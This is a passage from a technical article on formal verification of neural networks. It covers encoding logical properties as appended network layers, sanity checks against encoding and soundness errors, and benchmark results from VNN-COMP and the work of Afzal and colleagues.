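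GenBaB has to decide which operation to split. Trying every candidate would require a full bound computation for each, so it uses the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much a split would improve the result. It also has to decide where to split. For a ReLU the answer is always zero, but an exponential has no such natural point. Take exp(−margin), which appears in the confidence conditions, with a margin between 0 and 4. The largest distance between its chord and the curve depends on the cut:

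| Cut | Gap on the lower part | Gap on the upper part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| At the midpoint, 2 | 0.205 | 0.028 |
| At 1.2 | 0.103 | 0.090 |

The curve bends most at small margins, so cutting there halves the worst gap compared with cutting at the midpoint. Shi and colleagues compute good cutting points in advance and store them in a lookup table, so the search does not have to optimise them each time.

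Splitting at the exponential helps because the loss arises there, as it does in the ReLU inside a minimum. For the outer ReLU of a pure "or", the loss comes from the nonlinear operations in the original network, so the verifier has to split those. A branching rule that always favours the operations nearest the output would waste splits on the appended layers in that case.

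## Checking that the compiled property is the intended one

A verifier proves whatever condition the compiled network computes, so a mistake in the appended layers can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. If the compiled condition is too strict, the verifier may return false counterexamples, which the user can expose by running the original network. If it is too weak, the verifier may return a proof, and nothing in the result looks suspicious. Most of the checks therefore come before the first long run:

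| Check | Faults it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the formula and the layers on the same scores | swapped maximum and minimum, wrong constant, wrong output |
| 2. Test a clear pass, a clear failure and a tie | reversed sign, wrong kind of inequality |
| 3. Verify a deliberately false property | empty input region, unsound verifier |
| 4. Compare the bounds with actual runs | operators that the verifier bounds wrongly |
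| 5. Compare η with the rounding error | false counterexamples, hidden violations |
| 6. Look at the slope an attack would follow | attacks that never move |
| 7. Replay every counterexample | encoding error, solver tolerances, faulty output code |

### The formula against the layers

The user first writes the original condition again as ordinary true-or-false code and compares its result with the sign of the appended layers' output. Random inputs alone are a poor test. For example, the user might type a minimum instead of a maximum when encoding the condition that y2 or y3 stays below 0.6. When x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, both alternatives hold and the minimum is positive too, so 60% of random inputs do not reveal the mistake.

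The encoding has to be right for any scores, so the user can leave out the network and test the layers on a grid. The grid should include the threshold and values just above and below it:

```python
def original(y):
    return (y[:, 1] < 0.6) | (y[:, 2] < 0.6)

def appended(y):
    a, b = 0.6 - y[:, 1], 0.6 - y[:, 2]
    return b + torch.relu(a - b)

g = torch.tensor([-1.0, 0.0, 0.599, 0.6, 0.601, 2.0], dtype=torch.float64)
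y = torch.cartesian_prod(g, g, g)               # 216 score vectors
unsafe = (appended(y) > 0) & ~original(y)
false_alarm = (appended(y) <= 0) & original(y)
print(unsafe.sum(), false_alarm.sum())          # both 0
```

The first count, of scores that the layers accept although the property fails, must be zero for every encoding. The second count, of scores where the layers signal a violation although the property holds, can be positive for the circuit of sums and flips and for the margin tests. For a circuit that encodes an "or" of "and"s, each false alarm should stay within the 2η error limit.

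The user then runs the original network and the exported compiled file on the same sampled inputs. This catches mistakes outside the layers, such as a wrong output index or a preprocessing step missing from the export.

### Sign and strictness

Different tools and papers use opposite sign conventions, and the circuit's output has to stay below η for some formulas and above it for others. Testing one case that clearly satisfies the property and one that clearly violates it is enough to find a reversed sign. For "y1 stays below 2", the layers must accept scores with y1 = 0 and reject scores with y1 = 5.

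The same test finds misprints. Afzal and colleagues define the signal of a linear expression g inside an "or" as g + η. In a lemma in their appendix on strict inequalities, they state that this signal is below η exactly when g > 0. But with η = 0.2 and g = 1, the signal is 1.2, so the condition should be g < 0.

Ties, where an output exactly equals its bound, need a separate test. In the running example, y1 − 0.5 equals |x|, so y1 is always at least 0.5 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Bunel and colleagues append a layer that computes such a difference and then search for an output of zero or less. This search returns x = 0 as a counterexample, although the property allows y1 to equal 0.5. The correct negation is the strict inequality y1 < 0.5. If a tool accepts only "at most", the user can search for y1 ≤ 0.4999 instead, but a proof then does not rule out values between 0.4999 and 0.5.

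### Properties that must fail

A typing mistake, such as swapping the lower and upper limits, can make the input region empty. Every property then holds, and the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable". To rule this out, the user changes only the output limit so that the property becomes false. In the running example, y1 reaches 1.5, so a verifier should find a counterexample to "y1 stays below 1.4".

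A limit of 1.4999 also tests the verifier. Only inputs with |x| ≥ 0.9999 violate it, about one random input in 10,000. A counterexample or "unknown" is an acceptable result, but a claimed proof would mean there is a fault.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea on a larger scale in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Any verifier that "proves" robustness for an instance with one of these counterexamples is wrong. In the two networks they examined, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the version used in the 2025 competition has a counterexample.

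SoundnessBench exposed faults in alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. For one network with average pooling, alpha-beta-CROWN reported all nine false properties as proved when it split neurons, and six when it split the input. The fault was in auto_LiRPA, which always treated the step between pooling windows as equal to their width and gave no warning when it wasn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou reported all ten false properties of a network with tanh activations as proved, and Zhou and colleagues could not determine why. The benchmark tests only ordinary robustness, so it cannot find mistakes in layers that users append themselves.

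### Operators and bounds

An unsupported operator is harmless if the tool stops with an error. When Ladner and colleagues ran the 2026 competition, Agate could not process slices whose size depends on the input. The pooling fault was worse because auto_LiRPA accepted the operator and computed wrong bounds.

ACT, another tool in that competition, checks for such faults by testing whether the results of sampled runs lie within its computed bounds. A user can do the same with any verifier that returns bounds. Shrinking the input box to a single point also helps, because both bounds should then equal the network's output up to rounding. This test would probably have exposed the pooling fault.

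Replacing an unsupported operator with supported ones can introduce rounding errors. Suppose the user computes a maximum as b + ReLU(a − b) and sets b to −100,000,000 so that the result should always be a. With a = 0.5, this returns 0 in single precision, because single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart and a − b rounds to 100,000,000. A direct maximum operator returns 0.5. If the tool doesn't have one, setting b just below the lowest possible value of a avoids the problem.

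### Choosing η

A small η limits the error in a reported counterexample, but η must also be well above the solver's numerical precision. Afzal and colleagues used η = 0.0001 and saw no false counterexamples.

Whether an η of 0.0001 is large enough depends on the scale of the scores. In the aircraft property from the first section, the limit on the unscaled score is 1,500. Single-precision numbers near 1,500 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can change the score by about 0.00006, more than half of η. In the network's units, the limit is 3.991, and the spacing between numbers near it is about 1/400 of η.

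An "and" with many parts needs a larger η. In an "and" of n parts, each true part may add at most η/n to the sum. With 1,000 classes, the statement that one class leads all the others by some margin has 999 parts, so each may add only about 0.0000001. The gap between adjacent single-precision numbers near 10 is almost ten times that. If many of the inequalities hold only narrowly, rounding can push the sum above η and hide a real violation, and the verifier may then return a false proof.

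To choose η, the user can run the network in single and double precision on sampled inputs and note the largest difference in any score. A cautious user would set η so that η/n is at least ten times that difference. If an error of 2η is then too large, the user can switch to double precision or to the max/min encoding, which has no η.

### Attacks on flat layers

Gradient attacks need a slope to follow in the compiled network's output. Afzal and colleagues list the ability to use these attacks as one advantage of appended layers, since attacks cannot always handle a complex formula directly. But a ReLU's output and slope are both zero when its input is negative, so their circuit can be flat over most of the region.

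Suppose the property fails in the running example if

(y1 ≥ 1.4 and y2 ≥ 0.2) or (y1 ≥ 1.45 and y3 ≥ 0.2).

The violations are at x ≥ 0.9 and x ≤ −0.95. With η = 0.0001 and a start at x = 0.5, the calculation is:

1. The first "and" has signal 0.40005, because y1 is 0.4 too low.
2. It adds ReLU(0.0002 − 0.40005) = 0 to the output.
3. The second "and" has an even larger signal and also adds 0.

The output is 0 for every x between about −0.9498 and 0.8998, so a gradient attack that starts there has no slope to follow. The slope is nonzero only in two strips, each 0.0002 wide, at the edges of the violations. Random restarts can still land on a violation in this example, but that is much less likely when the network has thousands of inputs. A small η therefore suits branch and bound better than a gradient attack.

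The max/min encoding does not have this problem. At x = 0.5 its value is 1.4 − y1 = 0.4, and this value falls as x grows, so the attack moves towards 0.9. DNNV's sum of ReLUs also has a nonzero slope until every inequality in the "and" holds, and by then the attack has succeeded.

A maximum passes on only the slope of its largest input. An attack that has to lower two alternatives at once may lower one, raise the other and go back and forth. A smooth surrogate gives each alternative a share of the slope:

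(1/t) · ln(exp(t·a) + exp(t·b)).

The surrogate exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(2)/t, or 0.069 for t = 10. It can therefore be positive where the maximum is negative, so the user should leave it out of the network being verified and test each candidate with the original formula.

### Replaying counterexamples

For every reported counterexample, the user should:

1. Keep only the input and discard any scores that the verifier reports.
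2. Check that the input lies in the region.
3. Run the original network on it.
4. Evaluate the original formula on the resulting scores.

Rounding alone can make the second step fail. If an input's upper limit is 0.1, the nearest single-precision number is about 0.1000000015, which lies outside the region. The verifier or its output code therefore has to round inwards.

A mistake in the output code can lose a tool many points. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples in 2026 to a late bug in the code that processed them after the search. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, compared with 94 for the next tool. Each incorrect result lost as many points as 15 correct ones earned.

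Bunel and colleagues traced a different fault to a solver's tolerances. They gave the verification problem directly to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and it returned incorrect counterexamples for a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Such solvers represent each ReLU with a variable δ that should be 0 or 1, and require the ReLU's output h to satisfy h ≤ u·δ, where u is an upper bound on the ReLU's input. If a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero and u is 10,000, h can be 0.1 where the real ReLU returns 0. The solver also stopped as soon as it found an output of zero, so an error this small could make the counterexample invalid. A version that minimised the output and stopped only at a negative value solved all 500 properties correctly.

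All of Gurobi's incorrect counterexamples concerned properties that really were false, so a failed replay does not show that a property holds.

### Why a tolerance changes the problem

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this can make a true property false. Suppose the property is that y1 stays below 1.50005. It holds, since y1 never exceeds 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on inputs and outputs, however, two counterexamples become acceptable:

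| Submitted x | y1 | With tolerance on inputs and outputs | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | accepted | valid only within tolerance |
| 1.0001 | 1.5001 | accepted | incorrect |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | rejected | incorrect |

One verifier could prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. A tolerance on inputs is especially risky because the network can amplify it. If the output changes 100 times as fast as the input, an input tolerance of 0.0001 can change the output by 0.01.

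In 2026 the organisers therefore required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. They recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files. If the outputs also satisfied the specification exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could refute another tool's proof. Counterexamples whose outputs missed by at most 0.0001 went into a separate class, which earned full points but could not refute a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the reference outputs contain rounding errors too, so the class of a borderline counterexample can still depend on the software that runs the network.

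Even this limited tolerance does not suit every compiled network. With η = 0.0001 and an outermost "or", the circuit signals a violation when its output is at least 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.0001 lowers this threshold to zero, and since a sum of ReLUs is never negative, every input in the region would then count as a counterexample. It is better to apply any tolerance to the original scores, where its meaning is clear.

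### Rounding errors in proofs

Replaying a counterexample can show that it is false, but there is no similar test for a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can use rounding errors to break the guarantees of verified image classifiers. It also shows that an attacker who can change the network's architecture or weights can make CROWN return wrong results.

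In VNN-LIB 2.0, the user makes this choice explicit by declaring a type. Roy and colleagues explain that the type "real", used in the earlier monotonicity file, lets a solver ignore rounding. With a type such as float32, the property applies to the arithmetic that the deployed network performs. Few tools can check such a property, although PyRAT's developers describe its analysis on ordinary processors as sound for floating-point numbers.

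With other tools, the user can add a margin by proving F > 0.001 instead of F > 0. The margin has to exceed the rounding errors of both the verifier and the deployed network. Sampling can estimate these errors but can't guarantee a bound on them.

A second verifier gives some protection if it does not share the first one's code. Both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT used auto_LiRPA, so they made the same pooling error. If two verifiers disagree, *DelBugV* (2023) helps find the fault by repeatedly simplifying the network and the property while the disagreement remains. This leaves developers with a much smaller case to inspect.

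## Measured results: appended layers against direct logical constraints

Losing precision in a worked example does not mean losing proofs in practice, because a verifier can often recover by splitting. Afzal and colleagues tested their circuit of sums and flips on 8,870 benchmarks, each of which pairs a network with a property file. They took the networks and input regions from earlier editions of VNN-COMP:

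| Dataset | Networks | Nonlinear units per network | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3 | 512 to 1,536 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8 | 3,170 to 62,460 | 305 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 3 | not listed | 45 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1 | 13.16 million | 18 |

These add up to 458 pairs, so most of the 8,870 benchmarks must repeat a pair with a different property or threshold. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 pairs.

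### Three set-ups on handwritten digits

Afzal and colleagues compared three ways of running the same properties:

- **Marabou with direct constraints:** they wrote each property as a formula through the solver's Python interface.
- **Marabou with appended layers:** the solver received the compiled network and a one-line property.
- **alpha-beta-CROWN with appended layers:** this verifier received the same compiled network.

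The comparison covers only MNIST, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks. alpha-beta-CROWN performed best, followed by Marabou with appended layers and then Marabou with direct constraints. The paper plots the share of timeouts for each set-up but does not give the numbers.

The two Marabou set-ups differ only in the encoding, so they give the clearest evidence of its effect. On networks with at most 1,536 ReLUs, Marabou was faster with appended layers than with direct logical constraints. Afzal and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that Marabou can tighten bounds through a ReLU but can do little with an "or" written as a constraint until it splits the cases.

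alpha-beta-CROWN's lead is harder to interpret because both the solver and the encoding differ from Marabou with direct constraints. Afzal and colleagues attribute the lead to its attacks and its bound propagation. They could not give it direct constraints, they write, because it has no interface for complex properties. However, the competition's files allow an "or" of "and"s, so they could have multiplied out relaxed top-2 robustness into 144 short clauses. That run would have shown whether the layers help alpha-beta-CROWN or only make the property acceptable to it.

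Two of the MNIST properties also provide little evidence about proofs. For strong robustness with thresholds above 15%, every image either violated the property or satisfied it vacuously. Almost 99% of the smoothness benchmarks ended in a violation. Many of these verdicts probably result from the encoding, because the margin tests can signal a violation even at the original image. A quick attack can settle the property in such cases, which favours alpha-beta-CROWN.

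### How much the solver alone can change

In a 2017 experiment, Bunel and colleagues reduced every property to the same form, the sign of one output, and compared several solvers on 188 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex, the SMT-based predecessor of Marabou, solved 79.26% within two hours per property. Their branch-and-bound method, BaBSB, solved 98.40% within one hour per property and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

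BaBSB splits the input box and uses fast, rough bounds to choose which side to cut. On a sample of 20 properties, it spent 1.81 seconds on each case, versus 0.30 for Reluplex, but needed far fewer cases. A gap between Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN could therefore arise even if the encoding had no effect.

By 2026 this benchmark had become easy. In the competition described by Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each one. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, because Bunel and colleagues used a single processor core and these three tools had a graphics processor.

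### A weaker property with fewer proofs

The top-k experiments better test the overhead the layers add. Relaxed top-2 robustness lets the two leading classes swap places, and affinity robustness allows this only within groups the user defines. Standard robustness therefore implies affinity robustness, which implies relaxed robustness.

If the verifier lost nothing, the number of proofs could only rise from one row to the next within each dataset. The counts below follow from the percentages that Afzal and colleagues report for alpha-beta-CROWN:

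| Dataset and property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 63 (70.0%) | 18 (20.0%) | 9 (10.0%) |
| MNIST, affinity | 71 (78.9%) | 16 (17.8%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| MNIST, relaxed top-2 | 74 (82.2%) | 9 (10.0%) | 7 (7.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 220 (72.1%) | 44 (14.4%) | 41 (13.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, affinity | 162 (53.1%) | 29 (9.5%) | 114 (37.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, relaxed top-2 | 157 (51.5%) | 28 (9.2%) | 120 (39.3%) |

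On MNIST, as expected, the verifier proved relaxed top-2 robustness for more instances than standard robustness. On CIFAR-10, it proved standard robustness for 220 instances but the relaxed property for only 157. Standard robustness implies the relaxed property, so the relaxed property is true for all 220. At least 63 of the 120 timeouts were therefore on instances for which the verifier had already proved standard robustness.

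This reflects a loss of proving power, not a fact about the networks. Encoding error cannot explain the loss, because it produces false violations, and the number of violations fell from 44 to 28. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of bounding and searching the compiled network. This argument assumes that the time limits were the same for each property, since the paper does not state them.

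Afzal and colleagues suggest that the added complexity is responsible, in particular the "and" of "or"s in the negated property. This fits the earlier analysis, where the gaps in the upper lines were far larger than the circuit's η.

For MNIST, they suggest that the small networks make solutions easier to find. They also mention that alpha-beta-CROWN uses the optimiser Gurobi on networks of this size. Gurobi can represent each ReLU exactly, so loose linear bounds on the appended ReLUs matter less.

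The affinity results on CIFAR-10 support the same explanation. Birds, cats and frogs each form their own group, so for these images the affinity property is standard robustness and needs no nested formula. This may be why the affinity property yielded five more proofs than the relaxed one, even though the affinity property is stricter.

The verifier proved even fewer exact top-2 robustness properties on CIFAR-10 (45.2%), but this figure is not comparable because standard robustness does not imply top-2 robustness. The unproved properties may include false ones as well as true ones that the verifier failed to prove.

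Users can avoid much of the loss in the relaxed case. If they run standard robustness first and accept its proofs, they start with 220 proved instances instead of 157. For the remaining instances, they can use the eight-row specification matrix, which adds no ReLUs. Afzal and colleagues did not test either option.

### Higher confidence thresholds made proofs easier

Relaxed robustness with a confidence threshold is also weaker than standard robustness, and its formula is nested more deeply than the top-k formulas, but its results went in the opposite direction. As Afzal and colleagues raised the threshold from 60% to 95%, the verifier found more proofs and fewer violations, and it timed out less often. On MNIST, it never timed out at thresholds of 80% or higher.

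They explain that a higher threshold shrinks the search space, so bound propagation or Gurobi can settle most instances early. The size of the margins probably matters too. The margin test allows a wrong class to win by up to 0.41 at a threshold of 60% and by up to 2.94 at 95%. With margins that wide, even loose bounds can be enough to prove that an inequality always holds, and its appended ReLU is then stable and loses no precision. Relaxed top-2 robustness compares scores without this allowance. Bunel and colleagues also found in 2017 that properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy for every solver, and that those with a small margin were much harder.

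The network classifies one ImageNet photograph as a carpenter's kit with 94% confidence, but a tiny change to the image switches the classification to "abacus" with 38.23% confidence.

| Property | Result for this photograph |
|---|---|
| Standard robustness | violated |
| Relaxed, threshold 60% or 80% | timed out |
| Relaxed, threshold 90% or 95% | proved |

The verifier proved six of the other 17 ImageNet instances under standard robustness. It timed out on the remaining 11, both under standard robustness and at every confidence threshold. The appended confidence test probably did not cause these timeouts, since they also occurred without a confidence condition. Many runs needed more than the graphics processor's 32 gigabytes of memory, so Afzal and colleagues moved them to an ordinary processor. In the competition, where each instance had 20 minutes on average, alpha-beta-CROWN solved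 all 18 instances of the corresponding benchmark in both 2025 and 2026. The experiment shows that the method can run on a network with 138 million parameters, but it gives little evidence of how well the method scales.

For traffic signs, the results were the same at every threshold up to 98%, with 42 of the 45 instances violated and three timing out. The condition excuses only uncertain mistakes, but these networks can be as confident when they are wrong as they are on the original images, which they classify with 100% confidence. In one example, a network misclassified a speed limit of 80 as 120 with 99.99% confidence.

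Other confidence properties changed the difficulty only slightly. For strong robustness on CIFAR-10, raising the required confidence from 30% to 40% produced more violations but hardly any more timeouts. Strong robustness is an "and" of margins, so its encoding is simple. Smoothness needs both an upper and a lower limit on the confidence, and its timeouts rose slightly as the tolerance grew.

### Physical laws and controllers in the 2026 competition

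VNN-COMP does not test the same tool on a property encoded once as layers and once as direct constraints, and Marabou did not take part in 2026. The results can still show whether current tools handle conditions already built into the network. Three benchmarks in the regular track include such conditions: LinearizeNN compares a controller with linear models, LSNC-ReLU checks a Lyapunov condition, and ml4acopf computes violations of power-grid constraints.

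Ladner and colleagues report the following numbers of solved instances, counting both proofs and valid counterexamples:

| Tool | LinearizeNN (60) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | ml4acopf (69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 60 | 80 | 68 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| NeuralSAT | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| PyRAT | 60 | 8 | 40 |
| NNV | 60 | 9 | 19 |
| n2v | 54 | 0 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 15 | 0 | 17 |

LinearizeNN is no longer difficult, since CORA, Bright and nnenum also solved all 60 instances. Its appended part is linear, so any tool that can read the graph can attempt it. SobolBox also received a full score, but it infers its "proofs" from sampled outputs, so they are not guaranteed to be correct.

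The tools differ far more on the Lyapunov benchmark. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties and refuted 12, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds. No other tool proved any, though PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN proposed this benchmark, so it may suit their tool well. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN was the only tool to solve any of the 80 instances.

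Vibecheck's result makes it less likely that the benchmark favours one program. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several kinds of bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It finished second overall with 2,278.6 points, behind alpha-beta-CROWN with 2,344.0.

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 63 ml4acopf instances in 2025 and 68 in 2026. The sines, squares and sigmoids in the appended part therefore no longer prevent the best tools from reaching a verdict. They still affect which tool to choose, since PyRAT solved only 40 instances and NNV only 19.

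SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much these benchmarks depend on splitting. Kaulen built it as a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops there. The best tools' proofs and SuperSimple's compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 14 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 68 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | 62 | 17 |

Most of these conditions therefore cannot be verified with a few backward passes. The difference between the two tools' results shows that even an exactly encoded condition can take a lot of computation to verify. It does not measure the loss in the appended layers alone, because the original networks also contain nonlinear operations and the tools may differ in which graphs they can process.

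### Agate's last place

Agate's method is the closest of any entrant's to a general compiler from properties to layers, but it came last with a score of zero. Its developer attributes this to a bug in the counterexample output, and the results on individual benchmarks largely support that explanation. On safeNLP, a benchmark for sentence classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties, and the leading tools found valid counterexamples to 662 properties. On the aircraft networks, where 47 properties were false, it received 46 penalties. These counts nearly match, so Agate seems to have found the violations but reported them incorrectly.

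The bug does not obviously explain every penalty. On ml4acopf, Agate received 15 penalties, but alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at most seven can be false. At least eight of the penalties must therefore concern true properties. A fault in the transformation, the parser or the arithmetic could have caused them.

Agate's proofs reflect its solver more than its encoding. Of the 254 it completed, 247 came from safeNLP and the aircraft networks, and none came from LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU or ml4acopf. The solver uses plain intervals, which lose the connections between the quantities that the conditions in those three benchmarks compare. The same compiled model might do much better with a solver that uses linear bounds.

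### Benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0

The four benchmarks without a 1.0 version belong to the extended track and contain 50 instances each. The tools solved the following numbers:

| Benchmark | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, nonlinear | 50 | 49 | 49 | n2v 39, NNV 19 |
| Isomorphic aircraft networks | 50 | 38 | 40 | CORA 32 |
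| Monotonic aircraft networks | 50 | 50 | 50 | NNV 50, CORA 47 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | 0 | none |

Every solved instance in the last two rows was solved by finding a counterexample, so the perfect scores on these 100 instances show that tools could read the files and find violations, but not that they could prove a monotonicity or multimodal property.

The isomorphic benchmark is a better test of reasoning about two networks. alpha-beta-CROWN proved 46 properties, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. The networks are small, with five inputs, but the results are much better than those of Alberti and colleagues, whose verifiers all timed out when they compared two networks that CAISAR had merged. The networks, tolerances and tools differ, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the language.

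In the cruise-control results, alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Adding 34 and 17 gives 51 verdicts for 50 instances, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. The competition's rules allow this if the counterexample is valid only within tolerance.

Between two and five tools solved at least one instance on each of these four benchmarks, compared with eleven on LinearizeNN. Some teams may have skipped the extended track, and VNN-LIB 2.0 was new. Currently, a user who compiles a condition into an ordinary network can choose from more verifiers than one who states it directly in VNN-LIB 2.0.
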